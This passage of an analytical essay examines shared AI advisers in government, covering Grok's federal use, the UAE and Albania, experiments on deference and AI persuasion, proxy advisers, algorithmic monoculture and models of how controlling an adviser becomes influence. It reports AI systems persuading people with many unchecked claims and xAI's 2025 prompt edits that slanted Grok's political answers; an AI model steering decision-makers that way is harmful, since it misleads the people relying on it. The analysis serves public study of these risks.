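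Raskin and Garcia also asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November on ten subjects, several of which concern who can see the president's questions. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, they want to know whether AI companies can keep the questions or use them to train models, which outsiders can read the logs, and what stops staff from typing in classified information. They also asked about any occasion when Trump used a chatbot in front of people from outside the government, such as Musk. If the official's account is right, Musk, who owns the company that makes Grok, was in the room when the president revealed that he was thinking about capturing a foreign leader, so Musk would have learned this whatever the chatbot replied.

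The letter goes beyond the evidence when it says that Trump "consulted Grok—but not Congress" on the military operation. It begins by asking whether he consulted Grok. The only public account comes from an unnamed official, and the known questions were about how Venezuelans would react.

The White House has commented briefly on records but not on influence. The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions* quotes an official who told Politico, "The White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law." The statement doesn't confirm or deny the conversation, or specify which records the White House thinks the law requires. In April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional, according to House Democrats' Litigation Task Force, which is opposing that view in court. An administration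 that accepted the opinion could delete the chats and still claim to be following the law.

It is unclear whether the briefing took place. But the two congressmen will soon be in a stronger position to insist on one, because Republicans lost both the House and the Senate in November (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). Politico expected Raskin and Garcia to take over the Judiciary and Oversight committees if this happened, according to UNN's *Congress members demand that Trump preserve correspondence with artificial intelligence*. House committee chairs can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents, so Congress might find out what Trump asked if the chats still exist.

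### One chatbot in many offices

The US health department, the Treasury and the federal personnel office also use Grok to some degree, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. The Department of Agriculture is sponsoring an application by Grok's maker for a high-level security approval. In June, the Pentagon's head of AI said the military had used Grok in the war with Iran to help deploy forces and select targets, according to Știrile ProTV.

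The same family of models has served health officials, the military and, by one account, the president. An official in the health department and an officer at the Pentagon have separate conversations with it, and ordinarily neither answer takes account of the other. But changes their shared supplier makes to the model could affect all of them. A licence also doesn't show how much people use a product, and FedScoop reports that workers elsewhere have been harder to win over to Grok.

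In 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual "minister" meant to tackle corruption. It runs on OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud, according to Savage Minds. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT specialist, told Deutsche Welle that Diella was "just a chatbot" and that the public didn't know what data it used or who maintained it. Diella covers a narrower field than the Emirati assistants, and its title doesn't show whether officials follow its advice. Microsoft's reach is wider, since it provides computing or software for Diella and Maven and is also a partner in FedAI. Three governments with very different aims therefore depend on it to some extent.

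ChatGPT alone has hundreds of millions of users, far more than the 80,000 federal employees that the UAE plans to train. People ask the same product about an illness, a loan and a divorce, often without consulting a professional. Most of these users decide only for themselves or their families, whereas one minister's decision can affect a whole country. Dunn reports that every student at Oxford, where 31 British prime ministers studied, now studies with some help from OpenAI's products.

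### How the cases compare

Ratings of these cases have to separate what a system does from what officials have promised it will do. The ratings below are based on how people used each system, or how governments described it, in late November 2026.

| Case | Breadth | Joint advice | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor | High, by the government's account | Claimed, with no published example | Few users, but they run the country |
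| UAE's FedAI | High, through many separate models | None shown | Small so far, with half of federal operations as the target |
| AI in Britain's Spending Review | High, since bids came from many domains | Unknown | One process, with effects on many public services |
| Maven | Low, since it covers only defence | Possible within defence | Large within the US military |
| Grok in the US government | High | None shown | Several agencies and, by one account, the president |
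| Diella | Low | None shown | Unclear |
| Public chatbots | High | Possible if a user describes all the decisions together | Hundreds of millions of people |

Breadth and reach are already common, largely because general-purpose chatbots provide both. Joint advice across domains has been claimed but not demonstrated. The Cabinet AI Advisor and the Spending Review software come closest, because each serves people who have to weigh one department's plans against another's. Either government could support the claim by publishing a case in which its system advised against one ministry's preferred plan because it would harm another ministry's work. The published case would also need to include what ministers decided and how it turned out.

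## What happens when many decision-makers follow the same adviser?

An adviser has influence only if people act on its advice. Evidence on whether they do comes from experiments with chatbots and from older kinds of advisers that many institutions already share.

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice, often after seeing the system make a mistake. Suppose an official is right 70% of the time without help, and an adviser is right 90% of the time. The official would make 10 mistakes in 100 decisions by accepting all the advice and 30 by ignoring it. A high rate of acceptance can therefore be sensible, so researchers measuring automation bias need to see what people do when the advice is wrong.

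### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the ball costs 5. One group worked alone, and the other could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

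People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who could use the chatbot got 71.0% right when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when it was wrong they followed it 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out.

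But people can follow advice without being influenced by it. On the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, people consulted and followed it about 42% of the time, but the share of right answers was only 14 percentage points lower than without the chatbot. Many of the followers would probably have given the tempting wrong answer anyway.

Having the chatbot also helped on average. It was right about half the time, which gives an average score of about 51%, compared with 45.8% without it. If people follow the chatbot equally often whatever its accuracy, and it is right on a fraction c of the puzzles, their expected score is 71.0c + 31.5(1 − c), which is higher than 45.8 whenever c is above about 0.36. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of the research from the business school where Shaw and Nave work, accepts that deferring to AI can be entirely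 rational in well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

But people had trouble telling when to defer. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who happened to get more wrong advice weren't significantly less confident.

In a later experiment, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they consulted, while participants without money or feedback rejected 20%. Even so, they got only 45.5% of puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they had to solve without it. A city choosing a tram route would get even less help from feedback, because it might not learn for ten years whether the advice was good.

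### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A decision-maker who doesn't know the answer can postpone the decision or order a study. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six hard questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers picked details that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

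In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Another experiment also measured confidence on a scale of 0 to 100. Without AI, people were right 28% of the time and their confidence averaged 30. With AI, they were right 10% of the time and their confidence averaged 76.

The researchers then added small stakes. A correct answer earned ten cents and a wrong one cost ten cents, so answering made sense only if a person was more than 50% likely to be right. Even when reminded of the stakes before every question, people with AI declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without it. The stakes led people to ask the AI less often, on about 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared on the screen automatically. When there were no stakes, this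 automatic advice cut the share of questions people declined from 35% to 1%.

These experiments don't measure how often AI advice is wrong in practice, because the researchers chose questions to elicit wrong answers. Three newer models often got every question right except the hardest one. The stakes were also only ten cents, far lower than in a decision about a transport budget. But the results suggest a risk for questions that nobody has studied, such as how a new kind of housing will affect its residents. An official who gets a fluent answer from an AI might not order the trial that could answer the question reliably.

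### Signs of deference in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers began for their own reasons with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. The conversations came from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models rated whether each conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

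A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had already acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%, or about one in 5,600. For example, some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the second rate would mean 18,000 such cases daily. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

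About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. So people who check an AI's code carefully might still let it decide what to say to their families.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with at least a moderate risk than to conversations in general. A developer that trains its model on such ratings could make these conversations more common without intending to. The study can't show how many decisions Claude changed, because the researchers saw only what people typed.

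### Out-arguing experts

Most chatbots are not instructed to win an argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that were. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

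| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

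The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also rarely noticed inaccuracy, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied.

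Those experiments measured opinions, and the effects mostly faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. A fourth experiment measured a decision. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

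A short-lived effect can still change a council's vote the same evening. But participants in these experiments had agreed to text conversations of about ten minutes or more, and a minister might stop reading after two minutes. The donation experiment is also the only one of these studies that measured a decision affecting people outside the experiment. The puzzles and film questions measured which answers people gave, sometimes for a few cents.

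### The adviser behind shareholder votes

Investment funds have followed shared advisers for years. A fund may own shares in thousands of companies, each of which asks its shareholders to vote on directors, mergers and executives' pay. Proxy advisory firms research these votes and recommend how to vote. The largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), covered almost 40,000 shareholder meetings in 115 countries and had over 1,600 institutional clients, according to the 2016 paper that Malenko and Shen (2018) sent to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

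Relying on a proxy adviser can make sense for each fund. Suppose a better decision would add $2 million to a company's value. A fund with 1% of the shares would gain $20,000, but only if its vote changed the result. It wouldn't spend $30,000 on its own research, but it might pay $500 for a recommendation. If every fund reasons this way, ISS may be the only organisation that studies the question.

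It is hard to tell how many votes the proxy adviser ISS changes. *Seven Questions about Proxy Advisors* (Larcker and Tayan, 2024) cites a 2022 study by Brav, Cain and Zytnick, which found that opposition from ISS was associated with a 51% difference in support among institutional investors and only 2% among individual investors. But this doesn't show that ISS changed those votes, because ISS and institutional investors may independently oppose the same proposal, such as excessive executive pay. ISS has argued that its recommendations match investors' votes because it and the investors judge companies by similar principles.

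Malenko and Shen found a way to separate the two explanations. In 2010 and 2011, before making a recommendation on a company's executive pay, ISS looked more closely at the pay if the company's one-year and three-year shareholder returns were both below the industry median. Companies just below this cut-off should be very similar to those just above it, but ISS was more likely to find fault with the ones below.

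This method is called a regression-discontinuity design. The chance of a negative recommendation was about 10% just above the cut-off and 25% just below it. With 100 companies on each side, ISS would oppose 10 above the cut-off and 25 below it, so it would oppose 15 more companies for a nearly arbitrary reason. If average support is 3.75 percentage points lower across the 100 companies below the cut-off, the total loss is 375 points. Dividing this by the 15 extra negative recommendations gives a loss of 25 points for each one, or about a quarter of the votes, which is the effect Malenko and Shen estimated.

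*The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko, 2016) checked the method on votes where ISS didn't use the cut-off, including pay votes in 2012, and found no drop in support there. Companies would also have had difficulty getting themselves above the cut-off, since it depended on the share prices of their whole industry. The main limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that the design can't measure ISS's effect on other kinds of proposals, on companies far from the cut-off or in later years. The effect may have lasted, though, since the simple correlation between recommendations and votes stayed at a similar level over time.

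The votes on pay weren't binding, but companies tend to change their pay practices when more than 20% of votes go against them. ISS can therefore affect executives' pay by swaying investors' votes, even though investors don't have to follow its advice. Its influence was greater where many institutions had small holdings or traded often, which gave them less reason to do their own research. *Does Proxy Advice Allow Funds to Cast Informed Votes?* (2021) describes a growing number of passive funds that follow their advisers' recommendations mechanically, which lets activists affect company elections by winning over ISS.

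Companies also respond to ISS before it gives any new advice. *Proxy Advisory Firms and Corporate Shareholder Engagement* compares companies whose voting results fell on either side of the threshold at which ISS reviews how a company dealt with shareholders. Those that faced a review quickly began to engage with shareholders more. This may benefit shareholders, but other changes may not. *The real effects of proxy advisors on the firm* cites a 2013 study in which share prices tended to fall when companies announced pay changes designed to fit ISS's guidelines.

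Whether a shared adviser improves decisions depends on how much it knows. *Proxy Advisory Firms* uses a mathematical model to show that an adviser makes shareholders' votes better informed only if its information is precise enough. If it isn't, shareholders rely on the adviser too much and do too little research themselves. Malenko, Malenko and Spatt (2024) add that a profit-maximising adviser benefits from making its reports unbiased but its recommendations only partly informative.

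AI might end investors' shared reliance on proxy advisers such as ISS. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management business replaced outside proxy advisers with an in-house AI tool, Proxy IQ, for its US votes. If many large investors did the same, a single ISS recommendation would move fewer votes. But the new tools could still make the same mistakes as each other if investors built them on the same few models.

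### Credit ratings and Aladdin

Credit rating agencies show how a shared mistake can spread. Before the financial crisis of 2008, Moody's, S&P and Fitch gave their highest ratings to many securities backed by American mortgages. Banks and pension funds around the world relied on these ratings, so they lost money together when homeowners stopped paying. AI advice differs from these ratings in two ways. Many investors had to hold highly rated securities because of regulations or their own rules, whereas few laws require anyone to follow a chatbot. Ratings are also public, so anyone can compare them with later defaults, while a chatbot gives most of its advice in private.

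Aladdin, a risk-management system from the investment company BlackRock, is closer to a shared AI adviser because its customers consult it continuously. BlackRock uses it for its own portfolios and sells it to insurers, pension funds and other asset managers. It can estimate, for example, how much a portfolio would lose if interest rates rose. If many investors see the same estimate, they may try to sell the same assets at once. But Aladdin covers only finance, and specialists there can examine its formulas. Its customers also still have to choose their investments, whereas a language model can recommend an investment without a formula that anyone could check.

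### Three advisers or three copies

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar systems. Suppose a city asks three advisers a yes-or-no question and follows the majority. Each is wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two are wrong or if all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

So the city gets bad advice 10.4% of the time. If it has unknowingly bought three copies of one adviser, all three are wrong at the same time, and the city gets bad advice 20% of the time despite having paid for two extra copies.

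Real AI systems fall somewhere between these cases, even if different companies make them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models tended to share errors even across developers.

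Shared errors limit how much a city can gain by consulting more AI advisers. Suppose all the advisers are wrong on the same 10% of questions, perhaps because they learned from the same mistaken articles. On the other questions, each is independently wrong one time in nine, so each is wrong 20% of the time overall. A majority of three would be wrong 13.1% of the time. Adding more advisers of the same kind could never bring this below 10%, whereas a majority of eleven independent advisers, each also wrong 20% of the time, would be wrong only 1.2% of the time.

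When each city follows only one adviser, the average number of mistakes is the same whether the cities share an adviser or have separate, equally accurate ones. Imagine that 300 cities face the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a new kind of flood barrier is safe. If each has its own independent adviser that is wrong 20% of the time, an average of 60 cities will get bad advice, and usually between 46 and 74 will. If they all share one such adviser, the average is still 60, but there is a 20% chance that all 300 cities will get bad advice and an 80% chance that none will.

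Officials could break this pattern by catching the error. If they rejected bad advice as often as the participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment did, about 240 of the 300 cities would still follow it. If they rejected it as often as the participants who received money and feedback, about 170 would. Officials who check the advice by asking another chatbot might not do much better, because that chatbot may have learned from the same articles.

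### When a better adviser makes everyone worse off

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that companies competing for the same job applicants can each have a good reason to adopt a more accurate hiring algorithm, yet all end up with worse employees on average.

In an example with invented numbers, two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant who is still available. A shared algorithm ranks the good applicant first 55% of the time and second 25%. Each firm's own interviewers are less accurate, ranking the good applicant first 50% of the time and second 30%, but the two firms' interviewers make independent mistakes. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good applicant.

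| | Other firm uses interviewers | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses interviewers | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 44.4% | 40.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40.0% chance of hiring the good applicant, compared with 41.3% if both had kept their interviewers.

The loss arises after the first firm makes a mistake. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same faulty list. If the second firm has its own interviewers, they assess the remaining applicants afresh and often find the good one. Sharing the algorithm also means that both firms underrate the same applicants, whereas someone who does badly with one firm's interviewers may impress the other's.

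This argument applies only when decision-makers compete for the same things. Two cities that each build a tram line on their own land don't take anything from each other. But if both want the same engineers or the same government grant, the hiring example becomes more relevant. The result also depends on the numbers. If the algorithm ranked the good applicant first 70% of the time and second 20% of the time, both firms would be better off sharing it.

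### How accurate would a shared adviser have to be?

A shared adviser can be the better choice if it is accurate enough. The city that takes a majority vote among three independent advisers would do better with a single adviser that is wrong less than 10.4% of the time. If the three advisers share errors as in the example above, the threshold rises to 13.1%.

Whether the 300 cities do better by sharing an adviser depends on how the damage from their mistakes adds up. If each mistake does the same damage, sharing reduces the expected damage whenever the shared adviser is wrong less than 20% of the time. At a 5% error rate, the average number of cities that make the mistake drops from 60 to 15.

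But mistakes can make each other worse. If 300 cities flood at once, they compete for the same repair crews and emergency money. Suppose the total damage is proportional to the square of the number of cities that get it wrong. With independent advisers, the average of that square is 60² + 48, or 3,648, where 60 is the average number of mistakes and 48 is the variance. With a shared adviser that is wrong a fraction e of the time, it is 300² × e. The shared adviser is then better only if it is wrong less than about 4.1% of the time, roughly a fifth as often as the separate ones.

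These figures leave out how quickly people would find and fix an error. When cities follow different advisers, some build the barrier and others don't, so they can compare the results. If all 300 follow the same advice, there may be no other city to compare them with. But once someone finds the mistake, the supplier could correct the adviser for all of them at once.

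## How does control over the adviser become influence over decisions?

A supplier that can correct a shared adviser for 300 cities at once can also change it just as quickly for its own benefit. The cities would still hold the right to decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls this right formal authority and distinguishes it from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In the paper's examples, shareholders have only limited control over their directors, and top executives often rubber-stamp the projects that divisions send them. The adviser in the paper's model is a human subordinate, but the model also suits software because real authority in it comes from information.

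### How an adviser gains real authority

Suppose an official must choose one of several projects, or none. With probability E she finds out for herself what every project is worth. With probability e, independently of her, the adviser finds out. An informed official picks the project she prefers, whatever the adviser recommends. If only the adviser is informed, it recommends the project its controller prefers, and she accepts because choosing blindly could be disastrous. If neither is informed, she does nothing. The adviser therefore has real authority in

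(1 − E)e

of cases. If e is 0.9 and E is 0.5, that is 45%. If E falls to 0.2, it is 72%. The official then decides for herself in 20% of cases and does nothing in 8%, although her formal authority hasn't changed.

Good advice can cause this fall in E. Call the official's gain from her favourite project B, and her average gain from the controller's favourite αB, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the project suits her. She keeps checking until the effort of checking a little more equals the benefit, (1 − αe)B. If α is 0.8, improving the adviser from e = 0.4 to e = 0.9 cuts that benefit from 0.68B to 0.28B. If the extra effort needed rises in proportion to E, an official who was informed half the time (E = 0.5) will let E fall to about 0.2. The adviser's share of decisions then rises from 20% to about 72%. Slightly less than half of that increase comes from the better adviser,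 and the rest from the official checking less.

Even without automation bias, she has reason to behave this way. With B at 10, her average gain rises from 6.6 to about 7.8 and she saves time, and the controller benefits too.

Aghion and Tirole describe several conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, including urgency and overload. An official with little time makes only a cursory investigation. Overload has a similar effect. Suppose a mayor checks 20% of transport proposals and then takes on housing too, with the same total attention. She will check about 10% in each field, and the adviser's share in each will rise from 72% to 81%. She would be just as overloaded with two separate advisers, but each controller would have real authority in only one field, whereas the controller of a cross-domain adviser would have it in both.

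The controller could help the official check the adviser's recommendations, for example by giving her the evidence behind them. In the model, this benefits the controller only if β is larger than e, the measure of the adviser's quality. Here β is the average share of its best possible benefit that the controller gets when the official chooses for herself. If β is 0.8, the controller of a mediocre adviser (e = 0.4) gains from a better-informed official, because she will often find a project when the adviser has found none, but the controller of an excellent adviser (e = 0.9) loses. A developer may therefore have less reason to explain its system's advice as the advice improves, unless customers insist on explanations.

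An official who knows that some projects would harm her can refuse to approve any project until she sees proof that it is not one of them. This works only if she can verify the proof.

Real authority is hard to measure. Counting how often an official overrules the adviser misses proposals that nobody made because they were sure to fail. Aghion and Tirole also suggest finding out "who gets courted in the organization". If lobbyists switch from visiting the minister to visiting the people who write the adviser's system prompt, they believe that authority has moved, though they may be wrong.

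### Choosing what the adviser reveals

In that model, the official accepts advice because she is uninformed. A controller can also influence someone who examines every recommendation and knows exactly how the adviser works. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with an example in which a prosecutor persuades a judge to convict 60% of defendants, even though the judge knows that only 30% are guilty.

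In a hypothetical case, a council must decide on 1,000 planning proposals. It knows that 300 are good, but not which ones. It will approve a proposal if the chance that it is good is at least 50%, so without advice it rejects them all. With a perfectly informative adviser, it would approve the 300 good ones. But whoever controls the adviser wants as many approvals as possible, so they design it to recommend all 300 good proposals and 300 of the 700 bad ones. The council works out that a recommended proposal has a 50% chance of being good, so it approves all 600 and rejects the other 400, which are all bad.

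The council decides correctly in 700 cases, 300 of them approvals and 400 rejections. It would also have been right 700 times if it had ignored the adviser and rejected everything. The advice has therefore given the controller 600 approvals without increasing the number of correct decisions the council makes.

The controller can't get more than 600 proposals approved, because at least half of the recommended group has to be good and only 300 proposals are. In general, if a share p of proposals is good and the council requires a probability t that a proposal is good, the controller can get a share p/t approved. A council that could commit itself to a 75% standard would approve 400 proposals, of which 300 would be good.

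The result depends on these assumptions:

- The council and the controller both start from the same correct figure of 30%.
- The council knows how the controller designed the adviser, and reasons correctly about it.
- The controller can't hide or alter a result once the adviser has produced it.
- The council approves when the chance is exactly 50%. If it wanted slightly more, the controller would get slightly fewer than 600 approvals.

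The third assumption is the least realistic for an AI adviser, because a controller can often change the adviser's answers after selling it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a similar problem, in which a central bank's report is sometimes official and sometimes a message that the country's leader picked, and readers can't tell which. Suppose the council thinks there is a 10% chance that the controller has secretly replaced the adviser with one that recommends everything. The controller can offset this by making the official version a little stricter, and still get 600 approvals. But if the chance is above three-sevenths, about 43%, the council will ignore the adviser however it is designed, because fewer than half of the recommended proposals would be good even if the official version were perfectly honest. A controller therefore has its own reason to prove that it isn't tampering.

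A council that wrongly trusts the adviser is in a worse position. Whoever controls the adviser could get nearly everything approved until somebody noticed that it had stopped recommending rejections.

### Why advice on several issues can be more credible

Both models treat one kind of decision at a time. In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) study a biased expert who knows about two or more issues and whose statements nobody can verify. If a consultant earns a fee whenever a city builds a tram, the city learns nothing from her praise for the tram, since she would praise any tram. If she earns the same fee for a tram or a housing project, she still has a reason to exaggerate the merits of both, but no reason to lie about which is better.

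Suppose each project's quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The city's estimate for each then starts at 0.5. If the consultant reports that the tram is better, the city should raise its estimate to 0.67 for the tram and lower it to 0.33 for the homes. The two estimates add up to 1 whichever project she favors, so she gains nothing by saying the opposite.

A consultant who prefers one project can still be credible if the city knows her bias. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example is a news network that gains four times as much from exaggerating one scandal as from exaggerating another. Applying the same ratio to a consultant who cares four times as much about the tram's reputation gives these estimates:

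| Consultant's statement | City's estimate for the tram | City's estimate for the homes | Value to the consultant (4 × tram + homes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Favours the tram | 0.56 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| Favours the homes | 0.44 | 0.74 | 2.5 |

The city heavily discounts her praise for the tram but takes her praise for the homes seriously, so it learns mostly about the homes, where she has less at stake. She can't gain by lying, because the last column is the same in every row.

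Here she doesn't gain by speaking either, but she can if the city's decision has a threshold. Suppose she earns the same fee for either project, and the city funds any project with an estimate above 0.6. If she stays silent, the city funds nothing. If she says which project is better, the estimate for that project rises to 0.67 and she always earns a fee. The city also gains, because the project it funds is better than average. But advice can leave a group of decision-makers worse off. In one of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's examples, a defence lawyer admits that the defendant behaved badly in one respect but says they behaved well in another. Different jurors find different parts persuasive, which makes a unanimous conviction less likely, and the jurors can all end up worse off.

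Covering many domains can make an adviser more credible. One consultant advising on two projects can be believed even where two consultants with one project each would both be ignored. When the expert's gain is a weighted sum of the estimates, as in the table, an expert on ten issues can credibly reveal nearly everything except one overall measure of how good the projects are. An AI adviser with a known commercial bias could gain credibility in the same way, which would also make it more useful.

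For the expert to be credible, however, the city has to know what she wants, and what she wants can't depend on the facts. Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that she can still be credible if the city is unsure which of a few biases she has, as long as she knows about more issues than there are possible biases. But if the city is mistaken about her bias, it will discount the wrong statements.

### Keeping the best advice for oneself

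Whoever controls an adviser can benefit from it without changing anyone else's advice, by keeping the best version for themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that AI will especially empower people with access to the best systems, and notes that companies already use some models they haven't released publicly.

In the example of the city that must place one transport project and one housing project at site A or site B, separate advice leads it to split them for 12 points, while joint advice puts them together for 15. A company could sell the city separate advice and keep the joint version for its own property business. It could then buy land around site B before suggesting the better plan. The company would be using power, which Lazar (2022) describes in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options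 and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. The city would keep its formal authority but pay more for the land.

Private advice in ten domains gives a company ten private advantages. It gives the company further influence only if decisions in those domains affect each other, as they do in the land example. There, the 3 extra points come from combining the two projects, so a company with the best transport adviser but no housing adviser wouldn't know which land to buy.

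### Shaping the advice that others get

Lazar's example of a controller that shapes advice is Northpointe, which owns the COMPAS software. COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, and American courts use its scores when deciding whom to detain before trial. Its workings are secret. Lazar argues that in the past, no individual could influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions without going through the proper legislative and judicial processes, but Northpointe's chief executive could do so by telling engineers to use a different understanding of fairness.

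The engineers' choice of fairness standard can change many defendants' risk scores. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 defendants in group A would be arrested again, and 200 of the 1,000 in group B. The software labels 500 people in A and 200 in B as high-risk, and it treats the groups equally in the sense that 60% of those labels are right in each. But it wrongly labels 200 of the 500 people in A who would not be arrested again (40%), and only 80 of the 800 in B (10%). To equalise those two error rates, engineers would have to let the 60% figures differ or accept other errors, and different people would spend the months before trial in jail.

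This argument concerns what Northpointe could do and includes no measurement of how many bail decisions it has changed. Judges can also depart from the score. Still, if a new definition altered only 1% of 100,000 decisions, it would affect 1,000 people. COMPAS covers a very narrow range of decisions, so its owner's influence comes from many courts using it for the same kind of decision.

### Changes to Grok in 2025

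There is better evidence that whoever controls a general adviser can change its answers. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI repeatedly edited Grok's system prompt. In February, users of X discovered that an edit had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. The company blamed a former OpenAI employee, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

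On 14 May another edit led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", as it had in February. For a few hours, a single employee who had bypassed the company's review process was one of Grok's controllers. xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

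Other changes matched Musk's own complaints. After Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his long-standing concerns (WUSF, 2025). In July, the prompt included an instruction to assume that some information from the media was biased. Grok then told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation (Fortune, 2025).

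The New York Times tested these changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under the prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that in May, Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. By 6 July, with an instruction to be "politically incorrect", it named the left. A version for businesses, without these instructions, answered the 41 questions much more neutrally, which makes it fairly clear that the prompts caused the slant in the public version.

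xAI's control was imprecise, though. By 11 July, its updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025)). Days earlier, Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's explanation was that an update had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company then removed lines from the prompt to see which ones mattered. It blamed three, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. The other two told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. These look like instructions about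 style, yet they changed what Grok said about politics and history.

Such accidents give some support to the view in *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) that certain AI systems should be treated as a fourth kind of actor in society, next to people, states and enterprises, because their effects can't always be traced to one person's choice. *The Digital Gorilla* uses this category to describe what the systems do, without claiming that they are persons. In Grok's case, however, people at xAI wrote the instructions and could remove them.

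A slant can also appear when no controller asks for one. In a later test, 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but some of its answers were still exclusively left-leaning (The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*). A year after Musk promised to fix Grok, it evidently still didn't answer entirely as he wanted.

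These tests examined Grok's answers. None measured how many people voted, invested or governed differently because of Grok, so they show control over an adviser but only possible influence over decisions.

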